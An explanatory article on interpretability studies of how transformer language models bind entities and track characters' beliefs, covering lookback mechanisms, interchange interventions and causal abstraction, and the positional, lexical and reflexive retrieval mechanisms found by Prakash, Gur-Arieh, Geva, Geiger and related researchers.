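# Entity binding and belief tracking in language models: Atticus Geiger's studies with Prakash, Bau, Gur-Arieh and Geva

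## What binding is and how the two studies test for it

Binding means connecting items that belong together in a text, so that a language model (a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it) can later find one from the other. Take the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" To answer "Ann", the model has to keep track of who loves which food, because both names and both foods appear in the text. It can't have learned this pairing in training, since Ann's taste for pie exists only in this text. The pairing must therefore be in the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads, and not in the weights that training fixed.

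Pete and jam form one entity group, and Ann and pie form another. The query entity is the item named in the question, pie, and the target entity is the answer, Ann.

Two studies look inside models to see how they do this. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, trace how a model answers questions about what a character in a story believes. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, use longer lists of entity groups and find that models retrieve a bound entity in three ways at once. Both papers appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Nikhil Prakash of Northeastern University is the first of eight authors on the belief paper, and Yoav Gur-Arieh and Mor Geva are at Tel Aviv University. Atticus Geiger, the last-listed author on both papers, belongs to the research group Pr(Ai)²R and is also affiliated with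 the interpretability company Goodfire on the second paper. The findings are joint work, but Geiger's more individual contribution is the testing method, causal abstraction, which Geiger and other colleagues had been developing for neural networks for several years.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

The models in both studies are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream, and it updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to what is already there:

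new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. Because layers add to the vector, information an early layer writes at the token "Ann" can still be available many layers later.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query at the token receiving information, and a key and a value at every token that might send it. The larger the dot product of the query and a token's key, the more of that token's value the head copies to the receiving token.

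Attention in these models lets a token receive information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. In "Ann loves pie", the token "pie" can receive information about Ann, but "Ann" can't receive information about pie.

### The lookback

Prakash and colleagues kept running into one pattern of computation, which they named the lookback. Change the question to "What does Ann love?" and a simplified lookback goes like this:

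1. At "Ann", the model creates a source reference, for instance a code meaning "second person mentioned".
2. Attention copies that code forward to "pie". This copy is the address. Next to it in the same residual stream is the payload, the information worth fetching later, which here is the word "pie" itself.
3. When the question names Ann, attention carries another copy of the code to the last token of the prompt. This copy is the pointer.
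4. At the last token, a head turns the pointer into a query. It matches the key that the head makes from the address, so the head attends to "pie" and brings the payload forward.

This works like dereferencing a pointer in a program. The two copies need not be identical, as long as their dot product is high after the attention head turns one into a query and the other into a key. A payload can also be another reference, which lets a model chain lookbacks, as it does in the belief task.

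The lookback resembles the induction head, a mechanism discovered earlier that continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head predicts "B". This works because the token after the first "A" holds a record of what preceded it. The second "A" matches that record because it is the same token, so the model doesn't have to copy anything to it from the first "A". In a lookback, the model copies the reference both to the token that holds the information and to the token where the model needs it.

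Prakash and colleagues offer an intuition for why training would produce this mechanism. A model reads the story before the question, and it can't prepare an answer to every question that might follow. But it can store facts that are likely to be useful next to addresses as it reads, and build a pointer only once the question arrives. This seems plausible, but it is an argument about what would be useful, and their experiments don't test it.

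### Swapping states between runs

Both groups use interchange interventions to find out what part of a network does. They run the model on an original input while replacing part of its internal state with the state from a run on a counterfactual input.

Suppose the original input is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?" and the counterfactual input is "Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale. What does Tim love?" One guess is that the language model finds the position of the group that contains the query entity, then outputs the food or drink at that position. This guess is a causal model, a short algorithm with named variables, and its one internal variable is the position. The position is 2 for the original input and 1 for the counterfactual. If we set the variable to 1 while the algorithm runs on the original input, it outputs "jam".

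Now do the matching thing to the network. Save the last token's residual stream at some layer of the counterfactual run, paste it into the original run at the same spot, and read off the answer:

- "Jam" agrees with the causal model.
- "Tea" means that the pasted vector already held the fetched word, so the layer was too late.
- "Pie" means that nothing relevant had yet arrived at that token.

Repeating the swap at every layer gives a rough timeline of the computation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test cases in which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. Prakash and colleagues used 80 pairs of inputs per experiment, so agreement on 72 of them would be an accuracy of 0.9. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also use a finer test, comparing the probabilities that their causal model and the network give to all the candidate answers.

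The theory behind this comparison is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about neural networks but still don't understand them. They count a simple algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network, rather than a "just-so" story, when intervening on the algorithm's variables produces the same results as intervening on the matching parts of the network. Rubenstein and colleagues, and Beckers and Halpern, had already worked out in general form how to relate causal models at different levels of detail. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Geiger and colleagues with first using this idea to interpret AI models. The 2023 paper also extends the theory to variables that a network spreads across many neurons, each of which also carries some information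 about several other things.

That extension matters because a residual stream vector holds many kinds of information at once, and swapping the whole vector swaps all of them. For a narrower test, Prakash and colleagues gathered activations from 500 examples at a given token and layer. They applied singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies. They then trained a mask that keeps some of these directions and drops the rest. The training pushes up the model's score for the answer that the causal model predicts, and it penalises the mask for every direction it keeps. If V is the matrix whose columns are the kept directions, then W = VVᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace they span, and the swap becomes

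h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

Here h_o is the vector from the original run, h_c is the vector from the counterfactual run, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first term adds the counterfactual's content along the chosen directions, and the second keeps everything else from the original. When W equals I, the formula replaces all of h_o with h_c.

### What earlier studies had found

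In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in. They concluded that the model gives each person an abstract tag, called a binding ID, and gives that person's country the same tag. The tag appears to be a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word.

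In one test, they estimated the difference between the first tag and the second, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 on questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 on questions about the second, as expected if each person is now paired with the wrong country. Swapping the tags on the people as well brought accuracy back to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors of the same kind instead had almost no effect. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, but also report one question-answering task in which the model binds by a different method.

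Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argued that the content of the tag depends on order. They introduced the term ordering ID for an internal code for whether an item came first, second and so on among items of its kind. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, they found a direction along which the vectors for the boxes lined up by order. When they moved the vector for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone. Two steps gave the map. Further steps were less precise, as a third gave the map again and a fourth gave the string, skipping the coat listed between them. Dai and colleagues attributed this to each ordering ID covering a range of values along the direction.

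This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the answers barely changed when they shifted the position signals of the two people past each other. They made the shift after the model had built the tokens' vectors, so a code for "second person" written earlier would remain after the shift. Dai and colleagues also treat the two kinds of ID as interchangeable when each entity has one attribute.

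Prakash had worked on the same kind of box task before. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues identified a group of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that perform the task. When they replaced the other heads' activity with averages, accuracy matched the full model's 0.66 (guessing would give 0.14). The 72 heads pass along the position of the box named in the question, and the last group of them uses that position to attend to the right object. On the belief study's website, Prakash and colleagues describe this last step as similar to one of their lookbacks.

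By 2025, the usual view was that models find bound items by position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the clear evidence for this came from texts with only two or three entity groups, and that with seven groups position predicted the models' behaviour much less well. Research on how models encode binding has continued. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a binding subspace whose structure persists when the text is shuffled.

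Geiger also studied how binding arises. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small transformer from scratch on 17-line programs with lines like "k=2" and "j=k", and asked for the value of a variable up to four steps away from its number. For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model began answering with a number from the first or second line, a shortcut that is often correct. Later in training, it developed a general method, in which attention heads pass values along the chain of assignments, and ended above 99.9%. The finished model still tends to use the shortcut when the answer is on the first line, and the general method overrides it elsewhere.

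### Can a wrong account pass the test?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious objection to evidence of this kind. To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs an alignment, a map that specifies which features of the network's vectors stand for which of the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all information about the input, that each layer's vectors can in principle produce every possible output, and that the network does the task correctly. Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover the input from a vector and then produce whatever new vector makes the network give the desired answer, so the alignment can be perfect even if the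 network doesn't use the algorithm.

They also show this in practice. Their task was to continue sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Using a multi-layer neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

This problem weakens the two binding studies less than it might, because much of their evidence comes from swapping whole vectors, which involves no learned map that could solve the task itself. Such swaps are less precise, though, because they can show that the ordering information is somewhere in the vector but not which part holds it.

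In the subspace experiments, the only thing learned is which directions to keep, and the theorem doesn't cover maps that restricted. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps followed the network's real ability much more closely than flexible ones did. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, though, which suggests that even a linear map can learn a little of the task. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the information linearly. They also found that a flexible map trained on one set of names failed on new names, so testing on unseen material gives some protection against maps that learn the task themselves.

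Some swaps produce an answer that neither run gave, like "jam" in the example above. In one experiment by Prakash and colleagues, the original answer was coffee and the counterfactual answer was tea, but after the swap the model answered beer, as their causal model had predicted. This result alone wouldn't satisfy Sutter and colleagues, since one could train a flexible map to produce such answers too. But Prakash and colleagues also got the result when they swapped the whole vector with no training, which is hard to explain unless the vector held a reference to a place in the story.

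None of this rules out a different algorithm that makes the same predictions on the same inputs. Retrieval by position passed its tests on short lists, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed lists of twenty entity groups to show how much it leaves out.

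## How a model finds what a character believes

The right answer to a question about a character's belief depends on what the character did or saw, unlike the answer to a question about who loves pie. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others think and know "theory of mind". Many researchers have tested language models for it by scoring their answers, but Prakash and colleagues point out that scores alone can't show whether a model tracks beliefs or relies on surface patterns in the text. So they looked for the model's internal computation, using stories simple enough to analyze.

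### The stories

They wrote a dataset called CausalToM. In each story, two characters each take an object and put it into some state. In one story, "Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer", and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt tells the model that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that it should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the object. So Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but if the question is what he believes the cup contains, the correct answer is "unknown". Some versions end with sentences about who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer about the cup becomes "coffee".

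Existing benchmarks were unsuitable because most were too hard for the models, and the method needs pairs of stories that differ in one respect and still make sense. An earlier benchmark, BigToM, came closest, but changing one event in a BigToM story can make the rest incoherent. In one story, opening a gate releases floodwater, and the story no longer makes sense if the gate stays closed in the counterfactual. CausalToM avoids this by filling fixed templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states.

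Prakash and colleagues tried fifteen models, and only three got more than 80% right both with and without the visibility sentences:

| Model | Accuracy without visibility sentences | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.97 |

They studied these three models, using only stories that the model answered correctly. The results therefore describe how models succeed at this task and don't explain failures, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's drop from 0.95 without visibility sentences to 0.72 with them. Most of the detailed work is on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

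### The algorithm, run by hand

Take the story about Bob and Carla without visibility sentences, and ask what Carla believes the cup contains. The causal model runs like this:

1. Each item gets an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. At "beer", the model stores the address (character 1, object 1), and next to it beer's own ID, state 1. At "coffee", it stores the address (character 2, object 2) next to state 2.
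3. The question names Carla and the cup, so copies of their IDs travel to the last token of the prompt. Together they form the pointer (character 2, object 2).
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings back the payload, state 2. This is the binding lookback.
5. State 2 now serves as a pointer in its turn. It matches the copy of state 2 at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself. This is the answer lookback, and the model outputs "coffee".

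The evidence that the model uses two lookbacks comes from the interventions. In principle, one lookback could be enough, since the first already lands on the token that holds the answer and the model could fetch the word from there.

If the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains, the pointer becomes (character 2, object 1). This matches neither address, so the model should answer "unknown". The published pseudocode covers only questions where an address matches, so it doesn't specify how the model produces "unknown" when none does.

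### Testing each step

The clearest evidence comes from the last token. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues give both stories in the slides for their study, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*. In the original, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In the counterfactual, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills a bottle with water. The question in both cases is what Carla believes the cup contains. The answer is therefore the second state in the original story (coffee) and the first in the counterfactual (tea).

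When the researchers replaced the last token's vector at layers 34 to 52 with the one from the counterfactual run, the 70B model answered "beer". Beer doesn't appear in the counterfactual story, and it is the wrong answer to the original. But it is the first state in the original story, so the model would find it by taking the reference "state 1" from the counterfactual and following it in the original. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea", because by then the last token already held the word. These results place the answer lookback between layers 52 and 56.

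To find the addresses, they used a counterfactual that only reverses the order of the two story sentences. "Beer" then has the IDs for "first" in the original run and for "second" in the counterfactual run. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the original run with the same words' vectors from the counterfactual run, so that only the IDs changed. The question about Carla and the cup still produces the pointer (character 2, object 2), but that address is now at "beer". As predicted, the model answered "beer", most reliably when they swapped the vectors at layers 33 to 38.

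The swap doesn't have this effect in earlier layers, which makes sense if those vectors hold the word but not yet the IDs. It is less clear why the effect is strongest over so few layers. The answer lookback still has to find state 2 about fifteen layers later, and after the swap that ID is also at "beer".

The ordering IDs originate at the character and object tokens. To test this, Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual with new drinks and the characters and objects in reverse order. They replaced the vectors at the character and object tokens with those from the counterfactual, which relabels Carla and the cup as first. The model generally still answered "coffee" rather than "beer". The word "coffee" comes after "Carla" and "cup" and gets its address from them, so the replacement changes both the address and the pointer to (character 1, object 1), and they still match.

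They therefore repeated the swap with the state tokens frozen, holding the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" at their values from the unaltered run. "Beer" then keeps the address (character 1, object 1), the pointer changes to match it, and the model answers "beer". This worked at layers 20 to 34. The contrast between the two versions is good evidence, because a swap that merely confused the model about who was who would not be expected to work only when the state tokens are frozen.

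Other swaps changed half of the pointer. When the question pairs a character with the other character's object, the model answers "unknown". Changing only the queried character's ID created a match, so the model named a drink instead. These tests also showed that the pointer reaches the last token through the character and object named in the question.

Prakash and colleagues also checked the 70B model's weights. They had already identified the subspace that carries the answer pointer at the last token, and they measured how strongly each attention head's query weights read from it. The heads that read from it most strongly were in the later layers, as the swaps would suggest. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't depend on putting the model into an artificial state.

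### When one character can see another

The sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" comes after the story. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the model can't add Bob to the address at "coffee" and has to use the new information at later tokens.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model does this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence that states whether one character can see the other. One copy of the ID stays there as the address, and another moves to the question as the pointer. When the two match, attention copies information about the observed character to the question. If that information is Carla's ordering ID, the model can look up the cup under Carla's ID and find the coffee, even though the question names Bob.

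In the original story for their test, Karen fills a flute with soda, Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. Asked what Karen believes the jar contains, the model answers "unknown". The counterfactual has other characters and drinks, and the character in Karen's place can observe the other one. A successful swap should carry over the visibility alone and make the model answer "coffee", a word that doesn't occur in the counterfactual. The 70B model did this at different layers depending on which vectors the researchers replaced:

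| Vectors replaced | Layers where the swap works |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentences only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | after 31 |
| Both | 10 onward |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing only the visibility sentences or only the later tokens isn't enough. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between address and pointer. By layer 24 the pointer has already moved to the question, so replacing only the visibility sentences gives the model a new address with an old pointer, and replacing only the later tokens does the reverse. Replacing both makes the address and pointer match again.

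That fits a lookback, but it also fits a more gradual transfer, where the question tokens collect information from the visibility sentences over several layers. Swapping at only one place would then leave the model with a mixture of old and new information, while swapping at both would not. The evidence for the answer lookback is stronger, because the wrong answer "beer" shows which reference the model followed.

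It is also unclear what the visibility lookback fetches. The researchers blocked the attention heads at the second visibility sentence from reading the first visibility sentence, the second story sentence, or both. Each block made the interchange interventions less accurate. Part of the loss occurs because the second visibility sentence names both characters, and the model needs to collect their ordering IDs there up to about layer 15. But accuracy stayed low at later layers, especially with both sentences blocked, so the model seems to collect other information there as well.

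Prakash and colleagues speculate that this is the observed character's ordering ID. Stories with two characters can't confirm it, because a code for "Max", "the other character" or "everyone" would lead to the same answer.

### Other models and harder stories

The swaps gave the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. For these two models the researchers replaced only whole vectors, because searching for subspaces took too much computing power.

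They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM. In one pair of stories, the original answer was "almond milk" and the counterfactual answer was "thrilling plot". Swapping the last token's vector at layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the other state in the original story. After layer 59, the swap made it answer "thrilling plot". The visibility tests gave much the same results as before. Replacing the visibility sentence worked up to layer 17, replacing the question worked after layer 26, and replacing both worked throughout.

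However, the model stores the answer's ordering ID at the last token along quite different directions for CausalToM and BigToM. A tool that reads or edits beliefs along directions found in one kind of story might therefore fail on another, even if the model uses the same algorithm for both. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary because its stories don't allow all of the swaps.

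All three models they tested could answer questions about stories with three characters, three objects and three states when the stories had no visibility sentences. Swaps in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct again supported the binding and answer lookbacks. But none of the models reliably solved the version with visibility sentences, so the evidence for the visibility lookback comes only from stories with two characters. Three groups is also a short list, and position is a less reliable guide in longer ones.

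Newer models still have trouble when beliefs nest, as in a question about what Amy thinks Ben thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions in which every added layer of belief depends on a different event. Without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol got 92% of the one-layer questions right but only 32.5% of those with four layers, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16%. Twenty human participants, who couldn't reread the stories, averaged 6.7% at four layers. Extended reasoning raised the four-layer average of four frontier models to about 60%.

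You et al. then blocked attention to one paragraph at a time in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They looked at wrong answers that would have been right for a shorter chain of beliefs, such as what Amy thinks when the question asks what Amy thinks Ben thinks. Blocking the paragraph that supported the shorter chain had the largest effect in 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, while blocking the paragraph with the right answer had almost no effect. In lookback terms, this might mean the pointer leaves out some characters, but they didn't test for ordering IDs or pointers.

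### Keeping beliefs apart from reality

In CausalToM, a character is either right about an object or has no belief about it. For example, if Carla believes the cup contains coffee, the cup does contain coffee. So the dataset can't show how a model keeps a false belief separate from the truth.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) study that case in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, using texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it's red". They compare beliefs that the text states directly with beliefs that the model must infer from what a character saw. When the belief had to be inferred, swapping which of two painters the character saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. When the belief was stated, adding a sentence about who saw what changed none of Qwen's answers and 5% of Mistral-7B's.

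Steele and colleagues conclude that a model needs no visibility lookback when the text states a belief. The model must still retrieve "blue" from earlier in the text to answer the question. Their evidence for a lookback when the model must infer the belief is also indirect, because they changed the text and didn't locate the attention heads involved.

Stated and inferred beliefs both end up in what the researchers call the value slot, a few directions in the vector at the colour word. The researchers trained a subspace to control the answers for one kind of belief, then measured how well it controlled the answers for the other. A score of 0 matches the effect of a random subspace, and a score of 1 means the subspace controls the other kind as well as its own. Across three model families, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. The sharing was less even in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, where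 a subspace trained on stated beliefs scored only 0.47 on inferred ones.

The slot doesn't separate belief from reality either. A subspace trained on questions about Anna's belief also controls answers about the real colour, and the reverse. The separation happens at the end of the question, in a pair of subspaces that Steele and colleagues call routers. One selects the believed colour and the other the real one, and neither does much of the other's job:

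| Subspace tested | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot: transfer between belief and reality | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Router: largest transfer to the other kind of question | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

To check that the routing component doesn't itself carry a colour, the researchers took it from a text about a different object in a different colour and inserted it at the last token of the question. The model switched between the believed and real colours of the original object every time and never gave the other object's colour.

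A model doesn't necessarily use every subspace that can steer it, which is part of the worry behind Sutter and colleagues' objection. Steele and colleagues therefore removed each router from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B. Accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%, and on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

Their account mostly complements the lookback account. A lookback can compute what a character believes and put it in the slot, and a router then selects between that value and the real one. The router also doesn't seem to be specific to belief. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) trained subspaces in smaller models, each to control one kind of context, such as a belief, a fiction, the past or a hypothetical. Each subspace also controlled the other kinds, with scores of 0.71 to 0.89 across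 three model families.

If a model handles Anna's belief about a cup much as it handles a cup in a film, its success on such questions is weak evidence of a humanlike understanding of minds. Prakash and colleagues warn against reading humanlike cognition into their results. They describe the lookbacks as computational mechanisms, not conscious reasoning, and say the findings are not evidence of sentience or moral agency.

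## Three ways a model retrieves a bound entity

Stories with two characters are an easy test of retrieval by position because every entity group is either first or last on the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used longer lists to find where retrieval by position fails. They also varied which item in a group the model had to retrieve, whereas the questions in Feng and Steinhardt's work and in the belief study were only about the last item.

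Earlier work had hinted that the internal codes for position are imprecise. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model could reliably distinguish two binding vectors that were far apart, but confused nearby ones. The skipped and repeated answers that Dai and colleagues saw also suggest imprecise codes. If neighbouring groups have similar codes, a model should pick out the tenth group of twenty less reliably than the second of two.

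### What the model could carry to the last token

Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" To find "tea", the model could bring any of three things to the last token of the prompt:

- With the positional mechanism, it brings the place of Tim's group in the list, which is 4, and retrieves the food or drink from the fourth group.
- With the lexical mechanism, it brings the identity of the query entity, Tim, and retrieves the food or drink from the group that contains Tim.
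- With the reflexive mechanism, it brings a pointer that originates from the target, "tea", and follows it back to "tea".

All three are lookbacks that differ in what serves as the reference. In the lexical lookback, as the model reads "Tim loves tea", attention copies Tim's identity to "tea", where it becomes an address. The question names Tim again, which supplies a matching pointer.

The reflexive mechanism looks pointless at first, since a model with a pointer to "tea" seems to have solved the problem already. But suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" The target is now "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the text. The model can't store "tea" as an address at an earlier token, so a search for a token with that address would fail to find "Tim". It can get there by a longer route:

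1. At "Tim", the model creates a reference to Tim.
2. Attention copies this reference forward to Tim's bound partner, "tea".
3. When "tea" appears again in the question, attention looks back to the first "tea" and collects the reference.
4. The reference moves on to the last token, where it serves as the pointer that leads attention back to "Tim".

### Making the mechanisms disagree

In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of inputs for which the mechanisms lead to different answers under an interchange intervention. The original input is the text above, with the question about Tim. The counterfactual is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run.

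| What the model uses from the pasted vector | Value in the counterfactual | Answer in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the group | 2 | jam |
| Query entity | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the target | pie | pie |
| Nothing | none | tea |

"Jam" is the item in the second group of the original list, "ale" is what Ann loves in that list, and "pie" is the word the pointer came from. "Tea" is the normal answer, so an answer of "tea" means the swap had no effect. In the full dataset, each mechanism can point to any group in the list.

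The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model has to say which box an object is in, and the other uses sentences like "Mary performed pop music on the guitar". They also tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight more tasks, including Python dictionaries and laboratory experiments. Most of the results below come from lists of 20 groups.

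### Position works at the ends of the list

In Gemma-2-2B, the last token carries the information for finding the answer at layers 16 to 18, just before the model retrieves the word. The researchers swapped the token's vector at layer 18. The model answered almost entirely by position when the new vector pointed to the first or last group in the list, but position explained only about 20% of the answers when it pointed to a group in the middle.

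Many of the other answers for groups in the middle of the list were near misses. If the pasted vector indicated the tenth group, for instance, the model might name the item from the ninth or eleventh, and more distant groups were less likely. So the model has some, but imprecise, information about position there. The vectors for middle groups also overlapped, and the overlap grew as the list got longer, whereas simple classifiers could pick out the first and last groups from their vectors.

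The number of groups seems to matter more than the amount of text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 groups, the results still depended mainly on the number of groups. They also wrote 12 phrasings for each of the two main tasks, such as "was left in box B" and "ended up in box B", and mixed them at random within a list, which made little difference.

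Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran nearly the same test on 22 models, including the original nine. They replaced the vectors at the last token and at three others near the end of the prompt. The figures below are for the original nine models, in percent of all answers, averaged over all ten tasks and all places in a list of 20:

| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No effect |
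|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 17 | 24 | 31 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29 | 22 | 22 | 25 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 33 | 16 | 18 | 25 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 23 | 17 | 27 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29 | 17 | 11 | 29 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 17 | 16 | 36 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | 17 | 11 | 33 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38 | 13 | 17 | 29 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46 | 8 | 16 | 22 | 7 |

Position is the most common of the three mechanisms in all of these models. Within each family, its share rises with model size but never reaches half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found near misses, so many of the "other" answers probably come from imprecise retrieval by position.

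### The target's place within its group

In the middle of the list, the target's position within its group determines which of the other two mechanisms takes over. In groups of three items, the model relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the target is the first item, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it is the last, and on both when it is the second. Enouen and Galhotra found the same shift between the first and last items across their models.

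One would expect this from backward-only attention. In "Mary performed pop music on the guitar", the model can't mark "Mary" with either of the later items, so a question about who played needs a reflexive pointer. At "guitar", the model can store both "Mary" and "pop" as addresses, so the lexical mechanism works. The reflexive mechanism doesn't work in that case, because "Mary" can't receive a pointer from a later word. Both mechanisms can work for the question "What music did Mary play on the guitar?", because it names one item from before the target and one from after it.

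### A pointer or the answer itself

If the model answers "pie" after the swap in the worked example, the pasted vector may have held either a pointer to "pie", as the reflexive mechanism requires, or the answer itself. If it held the answer, the model had already retrieved the word by some other means, and there is no third mechanism to explain.

To separate these possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a counterfactual answer that appears nowhere in the original input. In the example, Ann would love cod instead of pie. Moving a finished answer to the original run should make the model output "cod", while moving a pointer to "cod" should fail because the original list doesn't contain that word.

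They ran this test on Gemma-2-2B. With the swap at the last layer before retrieval, the model didn't output the missing word. It fell back on position, and its answers scattered around the indicated place. One layer later, the same swap did produce the missing word. This suggests that the earlier failure wasn't caused by a mechanism that blocks any answer not found in the text, since such a mechanism should have blocked the word at the later layer too.

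The researchers chose that layer as the last one where the swap doesn't copy a finished answer, so the first result may seem built in. But that choice can't explain why the model gives the counterfactual answer at the same layer when the word is in the original list. A vector that already held the answer would produce it whether or not the word was in that list.

In some models, the boundary between the two stages is less sharp. Enouen and Galhotra saw a few finished answers in Gemma-4 2B just after layer 24, but full retrieval only from layer 30. They used layer 24 for that model to avoid counting finished answers as reflexive pointers.

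Another test blocked the last token's attention to the target word in the original list. When the swap came before retrieval, Gemma-2-2B no longer gave the counterfactual answer, even though the word was in the text. When the swap came one layer later, blocking attention had no effect because the model had already retrieved the word.

The experiments also show that the pointer must depend on the word itself. In the worked example, "pie" is in the second group with Ann in the counterfactual but in the third group with Pete in the original, so the pointer can't rely on its place or its partner. Before retrieval, the last token holds enough information to find "pie" in the list, but not enough to make the model output it.

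### Tracing the information between tokens

The swaps so far show what information reaches the last token. To find out where that information comes from, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also swapped vectors inside the list, using Gemma-2-2B and the box task. A short version of the original input is "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q. Which box is the ball in?"

For the positional test, the counterfactual lists the same facts in reverse order. The researchers replaced the vectors at "A" and "Q" with the same letters' vectors from the counterfactual run, so "A" now carried the code for "second". If the model finds its answer by looking for the second group, it should answer "A".

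In the lexical test, the boxes stay in order but the pen and the ball trade places. The new vector at "A" then has the ball as its address, and the model should again answer "A".

The reflexive test uses the same object swap but asks what is in Box Q. The new vector at "Q" holds a pointer to the pen instead of the ball, so the answer should change to the pen.

All three swaps worked about as well as those at the last token. The positional and lexical swaps took effect at layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive swap at layers 6 to 12. The reflexive swap's earlier timing is consistent with the extra step it involves, since the model has to collect a reflexive pointer at the question before the last token can use it.

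The researchers then used attention knockouts, which prevent one token from receiving information from another. They first cut the path between the last token and the query token, meaning the query entity's name where it appears in the question, over layers 11 to 16:

| Attention blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| From the last token to the query token | 37% |
| From the last token to the query token and the token after it | 8% |
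| From the last token and the token after the query token, both to the query token | 6% |

Blocking only the last token's attention to the token after the query token lowered accuracy by one percentage point. So most of the information normally goes directly from the query token to the last token, but some also passes through the token after the query token, which keeps accuracy at 37% when the direct path is blocked.

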